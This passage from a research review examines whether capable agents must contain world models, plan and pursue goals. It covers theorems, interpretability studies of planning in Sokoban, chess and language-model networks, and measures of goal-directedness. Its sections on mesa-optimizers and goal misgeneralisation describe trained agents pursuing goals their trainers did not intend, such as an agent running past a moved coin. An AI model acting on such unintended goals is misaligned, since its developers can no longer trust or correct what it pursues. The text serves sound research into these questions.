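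Suppose a robot's world contains a door that opens with probability p each time the robot pushes it. An experimenter gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways, and the first button it presses commits it to one of them. If it presses the left button, it then pushes the door 100 times and succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses the right button, it also pushes the door 100 times, but succeeds if the door opens more than k times.

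If p is 0.3, the door has a 46% chance of opening at most 29 times and a 55% chance of opening at most 30 times, so a perfect robot presses the right button for every k up to 29 and the left button from 30 on. The experimenter raises k one step at a time, sees the switch at 30, and estimates p as (30 − ½)/100 = 0.295. Repeating this for every state, action and possible next state recovers the whole world model from the robot's choices.

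An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point. If its success rate on every goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate, the error in p is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ))]

where N is the number of subgoals in the sequence. The door goal has 201 subgoals, so with p = 0.3 the limit is 0.046 for a perfect robot. It is 0.145 for one that may succeed only a tenth as often as possible, and longer goals reduce both figures. Rare events can still escape the test. A robot that could not tell a one in 1,000 chance from a one in 10,000 chance could answer all the 100-push goals perfectly.

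The result depends on long goals. An agent that has to reach a state in a single step only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for immediate goals, its choices place no useful limit on any of these probabilities.

In another test of the method, on a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals well on average.

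This kind of world model can be less informative than a causal one. If a heater raises both a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing that the temperature causes the reading. It would need to know this if someone put ice on the thermometer.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that sometimes act at random, provided δ is below ½. The proof fails above that limit because an agent could toss a coin on every either-or goal and still achieve at least half the best success rate.

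Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not act at random. The experimenter can ask for either one opening of the door or several failures in a row. With p = 0.3, a perfect robot prefers one opening to four failures (probability 0.24), but three failures (probability 0.34) to one opening. These two choices alone place p between about 0.28 and 0.32.

### From regret on a bet to a world model

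Few real agents are competent at every goal in a test. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only good average performance and also allows random choices. The proof starts with a single bet between two options that succeed with probabilities ½ + m and ½ − m, where m is the margin. If the agent picks the worse option with probability w, its success rate falls short of the best possible rate by 2mw. Dividing by the best rate gives

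regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

With a margin of ¼, the options succeed 75% and 25% of the time, and regret is two-thirds of w, the probability that the agent chooses wrongly. An agent that chooses wrongly 10% of the time succeeds 70% of the time instead of 75%, which is a regret of 6.7%. If regret is at most 1%, the agent chooses wrongly at most 1.5% of the time. But with a margin of only 0.01, tossing a coin gives a regret of just 2%, so low regret is little evidence that an agent chooses well between nearly equal options.

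Nayebi applies this to either-or goals like the one with the door, using n attempts and every value of k from 0 to n. Only values of k near the switching point give nearly even bets, and regret limits mistakes on all the others. For any margin γ between 0 and ½, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

t/√n + regret/c + terms of order 1/n

with t = √[(1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)] and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The first term allows for arbitrary choices on the nearly even bets, and the second covers mistakes on the clear ones. With a margin of ¼, t is about 1.73 and c is about 0.67. If n is 10,000 and the average regret is 0.01, the two terms are 0.017 and 0.015, so the average error is at most about 0.03. More attempts reduce only the first term.

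An agent can have low average regret without knowing anything about its world. Suppose a world has 100 states, and taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. An agent that always bets on "at most k" wins every bet about transitions to the other 99 states, so its average regret is only about 0.01. Estimating every transition probability as zero also gives an average error of 0.01, so a limit of 0.03 on the average error is uninformative in this world. The stricter assumption of Richens and colleagues excludes this agent, because the agent fails completely on bets about the transitions that do occur.

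Even a perfect model of this kind does not show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose each of two buttons lights a lamp half the time, and the left button has just lit it. The right button might have been certain to light it too, or certain not to, and both possibilities are consistent with those probabilities.

### Memory when the agent cannot see everything

Agents often cannot observe the full state of the world. Cifuentes's theorem still holds for such agents, but its goals refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The goals also have no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can succeed by moving at random. It only has to know which option is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if slowness were penalized or if goals referred only to what the agent can observe.

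In Nayebi's tests, the agent instead bets on whether a particular observation will follow a specified sequence of actions. Low average regret again limits wrong bets when the margin is large. Nayebi also requires each answer to be clearly right in a reasonable share of cases, to rule out an agent that always gives the same answer.

These bets show which outcome is more likely but not how likely it is, since an agent bets the same way at 60% as at 90%. An experimenter can estimate the probability by offering the agent a choice between the test and lotteries with known chances of winning. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error is at most 2 × regret + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.15.

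The theorem on memory compares pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Suppose an agent saw someone put a key in either the left or the right drawer, and both drawers are now closed. There is a 75% chance that the key is still where it was put. The agent must bet on whether opening the left drawer will reveal the key. It should bet "yes" if it saw the key go into the left drawer and "no" if it saw the key go into the right one. If its memory is identical in both cases, it bets "yes" equally often in both, so its chances of making the wrong bet in the two cases add up to 1. Its average regret across the two cases is then at least ⅓.

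An agent with low regret therefore cannot often confuse histories that require opposite bets. It does so in at most a fraction 2 × regret/c of tested cases, which is 3% for a regret of 0.01 and a margin of ¼.

### What "informational modularity" means

Nayebi also considers tests that fall into separate blocks, such as questions about keys and questions about the weather. If a block makes up a share s of all the tests, the share of cases within it in which memory merges histories that need opposite bets is at most

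2 × regret / (s × c)

As regret approaches zero, memory must keep the distinctions that each block of tasks needs, which Nayebi calls informational modularity. For a block that makes up a tenth of the tests, a regret of 0.01 gives a limit of 30%, so the guarantee is weak for rare tasks.

The theorem does not require an agent to store these distinctions in separate parts of its memory. For example, an agent might have to remember whether the key is on the left or the right and whether rain is coming. It could use one memory cell for each fact, or a single cell with four values, one for each combination. Both designs satisfy the theorem, but only the first stores the two facts separately. An agent can therefore have informational modularity even if its wiring is completely tangled, whereas the circuits that evolved under modularly varying goals were separate.

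Nayebi also proves that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests and remember no more than the clear bets require, their memories must match up to a relabelling of the states. This theorem, too, leaves open how the information in memory is arranged. In another result, Nayebi proves that an agent must remember which regime it is in, such as a safe or a dangerous season, if the regime reverses the correct bet. Nayebi compares such persistent variables to emotions, but the proof requires only that memory distinguish the regimes.

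### Predictive information without search or goals

A giant table listing the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy all these theorems. An experimenter could recover a world model from it, but the table would never search for a plan. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Their conclusion that no "model-free" path leads to general agents is right about the information such agents need, but it does not imply that they have a separate component that simulates the world. To conclude that an agent plans, one still needs the argument that selection favours shorter descriptions, or a memory limit that rules out the table.

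The theorems also do not depend on a solution's width or the path that led to it. They concern only behaviour, so they apply equally to a wide solution and a sharp one that computes the same function, such as (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the product model. They do not show that evolution or gradient descent will produce an agent that meets the performance standard. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have evolved world models because they had to get simple navigation choices right the first time. The theorem would apply only if those choices resembled the tested goals closely enough.

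In the two theorems about recovering a model from multi-step goals, and in Nayebi's bets, someone else gives the agent its task. The robot pushes the door 100 times because the experimenter asked it to, and it would try equally hard to keep the door shut if asked. An agent could pass every test and still do nothing when nobody gave it a goal.

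## Evidence for planning and goals in trained and evolved systems

A giant table of best moves could satisfy the theorems about world models, so researchers cannot conclude from good performance that a system plans. They have to look inside the system, change what they find and see whether its behaviour changes. They have done this most thoroughly for networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

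### Reading a plan from a Sokoban network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in search or simulator of the game. Its three layers each ran three times before every move, and it kept its internal state from one move to the next. After 250 million moves of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels, each with four boxes on an 8 × 8 board.

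Earlier researchers had noticed that such networks solve more levels if the agent has to stand still for a few moves first. The networks may use the extra computation to plan, but it could also help in other ways, so Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The team trained linear probes, which are classifiers that use weighted sums of these numbers, to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen.

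In the second layer, the box probe found 92% of the squares from which a box would next move up, and 91% of its "up" predictions were correct. Results were similar for the other directions. A probe given only the contents of the same board square found none of these squares. The F1 score combines the share of squares found with the share of predictions that were correct, and its maximum is 1. A probe given a 3 × 3 block of the board scored 0.40 to 0.42 for the four box directions, while one given the same block of the network's second layer scored 0.93 to 0.94.

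A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used what the probe found, the team designed levels in which it normally took a short route but could also take a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction to the start of the long route. The change counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route, which meant walking it in half of the 400 levels and pushing a box along it in the other half.

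| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe patterns | Agent's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes had therefore found something that guides the network's moves many steps later. In one set of levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that leads to another box. The network failed all 200 of these levels unless it had extra time, but a similar change, writing part of the right plan into its state, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

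The network needed more time when corridors were longer, as one would expect of a search that spreads across the board. It solved at least half the levels without waiting when corridors were two squares long, but had to wait two moves to do so when they were 10 squares long and three moves when they were 14. During the wait, the decoded plan grew backwards from the far end of the corridor to the entrance, and the network then changed its first push.

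Planning and the benefit from waiting also arose together during training. The team saved the network after every million moves for the first 50 million, and the versions with more readable plans solved more additional levels when given five moves to wait. This is weak evidence on its own, because many things improve together early in training, but it is consistent with the results of the interventions.

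Bush and colleagues also varied the architecture. A one-layer network that ran nine times per move solved 84.9% of new levels, and a nine-layer network that ran once per move solved 94.2%. Both contained readable plans. A plain feedforward network with 24 blocks and no memory also contained readable plans, which it refined from block to block, so repeated passes are not essential for forming plans.

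However, all these networks were convolutional, so they applied the same small set of weights at every square. The grid search from the compression argument also repeats one local rule at every square, so a convolutional network can represent it with unusually few weights. The results were less clear in Mini PacMan, a maze game with moving ghosts, where probes could predict some of the agent's next 16 steps but found little sign of a complete route.

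### How the plan grows and where it fails

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the algorithm in the weights of a similar network. Its three layers contain 96 channels, each of which is a map of the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will later leave that square in a particular direction. Anyone who knows the labels can read the plan without a probe. The network builds it in four steps:

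1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and mark the first squares of possible paths.
2. Other weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to continue until it meets an obstacle.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase it. Another path can then grow from an earlier square.
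4. If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Some channels store moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs these channels when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

The team tested this account by intervening on the network. When they erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. To test step 3, they changed the negative values beside a failing path to positive ones. The path then survived in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

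The algorithm has a limited range. Training boards measured 10 × 10, including the outer walls. The network could solve zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed on all larger ones, because the values in its path channels faded after 10 to 15 squares and the two ends of a long path never met. Multiplying some of its recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25, but larger multipliers could trap the plan in a loop. Unlike the search routine in the compression argument, this algorithm relies on weights tuned to the distances in its training boards.

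The competition between directions was in place after 19 million of 2 billion training steps. Four more networks with different random starting weights developed similar path channels and extension weights. This consistency suggests a strong bias towards the solution, but the bias could come from the architecture, the game or the training method, since all five runs shared them.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, which by Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both search and an internal objective. The evidence for search is very strong, but the objective is harder to find. Training penalized the network 0.1 points per move, yet the path channels do not record a path's length. In one test, the researchers started the network with two half-built paths that each needed two more squares, and it chose the 13-move path over the 7-move path. The network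 usually picks short paths only because their ends meet sooner, so its preference for them comes from how the search runs, not from a score that the search uses.

### Look-ahead in chess and language

Chess is a harder test because an opponent replies to every move. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit tree search. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network without the search. In puzzles with one clearly best line of play, a probe could predict the player's second move in that line with 92% accuracy.

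*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studies longer sequences of moves in the same network, which has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Cruz mainly used activation patching. He made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then copied the network's activity for one square from the changed position into the original one. If the network became less likely to choose the right move, that square had carried important information.

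The destination of the fifth move, counting both players' moves, affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh move had a weaker effect, and probes predicted it only slightly better from the trained network than from an untrained one. One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, carried information from the squares of the third and fifth moves back to the square of the first. In 609 positions with two almost equally good lines, Cruz found that disrupting the later move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other.

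This suggests that the network compares alternatives, but the evidence is weaker than in Sokoban. No patch on the opponent's replies had a clear direct effect, although probes could find some information about them. The mechanisms also differed between types of position, such as those with and without a forced checkmate. Cruz accepts that sophisticated pattern matching could explain the results. Nobody varied the training. The network's training targets came from the engine's own tree search, so it may have learned to look ahead by imitating a system that already did.

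Language models plan at least over short distances. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word.

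The model therefore chose a rhyme first and then composed words leading to it. This fits a weak definition of planning, but considering a few candidate rhymes is far from searching through long sequences of actions. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that this kind of analysis explains a model's behavior on one prompt, whereas an account of the weights covers every input.

Models that reason in writing provide another kind of evidence. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which sometimes identifies a mistake in its written reasoning and changes course. Readers can see this search in the text, but the text alone does not show how much planning happens within each step. The couplet experiment and the DeepSeek example both come from finished models, so neither isolates what caused planning to appear.

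### Planning in a larger world

Players can see the whole board in Sokoban and chess, but Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents that saw only a 9 × 11 window of a world measuring 96 × 96 squares. To survive, the agents had to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. They first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. They were more likely to return to places with more cows and less likely to return where they had met predators.

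Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that a linear decoder could use an agent's recurrent state to predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance, and they treat this as evidence of planning. However, an agent halfway along a familiar route has a predictable future whether or not it has considered alternatives. Unlike Bush and colleagues, the team did not alter the decoded positions to see whether the agent would go somewhere else.

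The ability also depended on an extra training objective, which rewarded the network for reporting its current position. Without this objective, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large worlds but not in small ones. Reward for survival was therefore not enough to produce this map-like representation. Agents without recurrent memory also did much worse.

In a rough test of compression, the researchers also removed 90% of the weights in the recurrent part of the network during training. Performance and behaviour barely changed, and position became somewhat easier to decode. Removing weights can shorten a network's description, but here it did not produce planning-like behaviour that the full network lacked.

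None of these planning experiments varied the width of minima. An experiment could do this by training many Sokoban networks with the same architecture and levels, with and without a pressure towards flat minima, and comparing the plans of networks that solve equally many levels. Adding easy or repetitive levels to some runs would also test whether varied tasks favour search over stored responses.

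### Evolved agents and animals

Artificial evolution has produced goal-directed behaviour without any sign of a plan. Randall Beer (2003) evolved a small recurrent network that moved a simulated agent from side to side under falling objects. The agent caught circles and avoided diamonds from many starting positions, so an observer could predict its movements well from these outcomes. Beer attributed the behaviour to continuous interaction between the network, its sensors and the object. The agent scanned each object by moving back and forth, then settled under it or moved away.

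Selection for catching and avoiding was enough to produce a system that is goal-directed in the weak sense. The task did not require the agent to compare sequences of future actions, so the result provides little evidence about whether evolution would produce search in tasks that require it.

Animals provide better evidence that evolution can produce planning. Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that when a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, cells in its hippocampus that normally signal its location can briefly signal places further along one path and then the other. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that ants and bees also show planning-like behaviour, although they lack the brain system that mammals use to map their surroundings.

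Making a reward unpleasant can test whether an animal's behaviour is goal-directed or habitual. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then paired the pellets with illness. When the rats next had access to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, those that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed less, while those that had earned 500 pressed much as before. The first group's behaviour depended on the value of the outcome, but the second group had apparently formed a habit. More practice at an unchanging task had made the behaviour less goal-directed, which fits the idea that stored responses are enough when situations repeat.

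But Adams varied rats' learning within their lifetimes, not their evolution. Humans plan, and their use of contraception shows that evolved planners can pursue goals that conflict with reproduction. However, all animals with brains come from a single history of life that nobody can rerun, and their ancestors faced mutation, varied environments, brain tissue that used a lot of energy, and a small genome all at once. This shows that selection can produce planners with goals of their own, but not which of these pressures was responsible or how often planners would appear if evolution started again.

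### How goals carry over from training

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its trainers did not intend. In the best-known example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. More varied training improved the goal in this case. When they put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the agent made this error much less often.

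In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when training changes an agent's goal. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one goal each, and another 96 learned one goal and then a second. The researchers tested all 108 in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. The 276 object pairs included new colours and shapes.

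Training had never required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If object A scores one point more than object B, and B one point more than object C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents thus had fairly coherent preferences, but this does not show that they searched for routes.

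Shape usually affected these preferences more than colour did, which matches a known bias of convolutional networks. Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it learned to value the second goal's new feature less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the two stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

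Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which training adjusts a few hidden values in whichever direction increases reward. A simplified version shows why the order matters. In it, an agent reaches an object with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v is the sum of the values it gives to the object's colour and shape. Each value then grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p).

An agent with no preferences has p = 0.5, so the rate is 0.25. If an agent has already learned to value red at 3 and its new goal is a red diamond, p is 0.95 and the rate is 0.045. The agent already gets most of the reward by pursuing red things, so at first it learns to value diamonds less than a fifth as fast as an agent with no preferences. If an agent learns about diamonds before red, it can end up strongly preferring diamonds.

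The experiment varied the goals and their order but kept the architecture the same, and it did not vary or measure width. Because order had an effect, an observer also cannot tell what an agent has learned to pursue from its final task and score. These were small networks in simple mazes, but the same question arises for language models, which developers also train in several stages.

### Measuring goal-directedness

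Behavioural measures ask how well a goal predicts a system's actions. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed one in 2024. It compares two predictions: one assumes that the system tends to choose actions that serve a given goal, with the strength of this tendency fitted to its behaviour, and the other assumes that it acts at random. The score is

average of log₂(probability under the goal model / probability under random choice)

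Suppose a mouse can turn left or right and the cheese is always on one side. If the mouse turns towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal model also predicts 80%, and the score is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that turns at random scores 0.

A mouse could score poorly because it does not want cheese or because it has a poor sense of smell. Tom Everitt and colleagues therefore suggested measuring a system's abilities separately, then comparing its behaviour with the best it could do with those abilities.

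Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure of goal-directedness is fully objective. Someone has to choose the goal before calculating the score, and many goals fit the same behaviour. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might be pursuing that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger. The calculation also treats the rest of the world as having no strategy. If two mice compete for the cheese, each may try to predict the other's prediction, and the calculations can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

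Judging goal-directedness from a system's internals still depends on the observer's choices. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method by Xu and Rivera, who trained a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's activity. The classifier learned from networks trained with either sparse or frequent feedback, and the method treated those trained with sparse feedback as more goal-directed. The classifier can be no more reliable than that assumption.

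As the objection says, a score measures the fit between a system and someone's description of it. But some descriptions are better than others, because their predictions of new behaviour can be wrong. The scores in Brown and Young's experiment, for example, could have failed on unseen pairs. The objection applies less to the Sokoban interventions, because changing the planned route changed the network's moves, whether or not anyone called the network goal-directed. However, a test can distinguish two goals only if they lead to different actions, so no score from the training mazes could distinguish Hubinger and colleagues' door-seeking agent from one that seeks red things.
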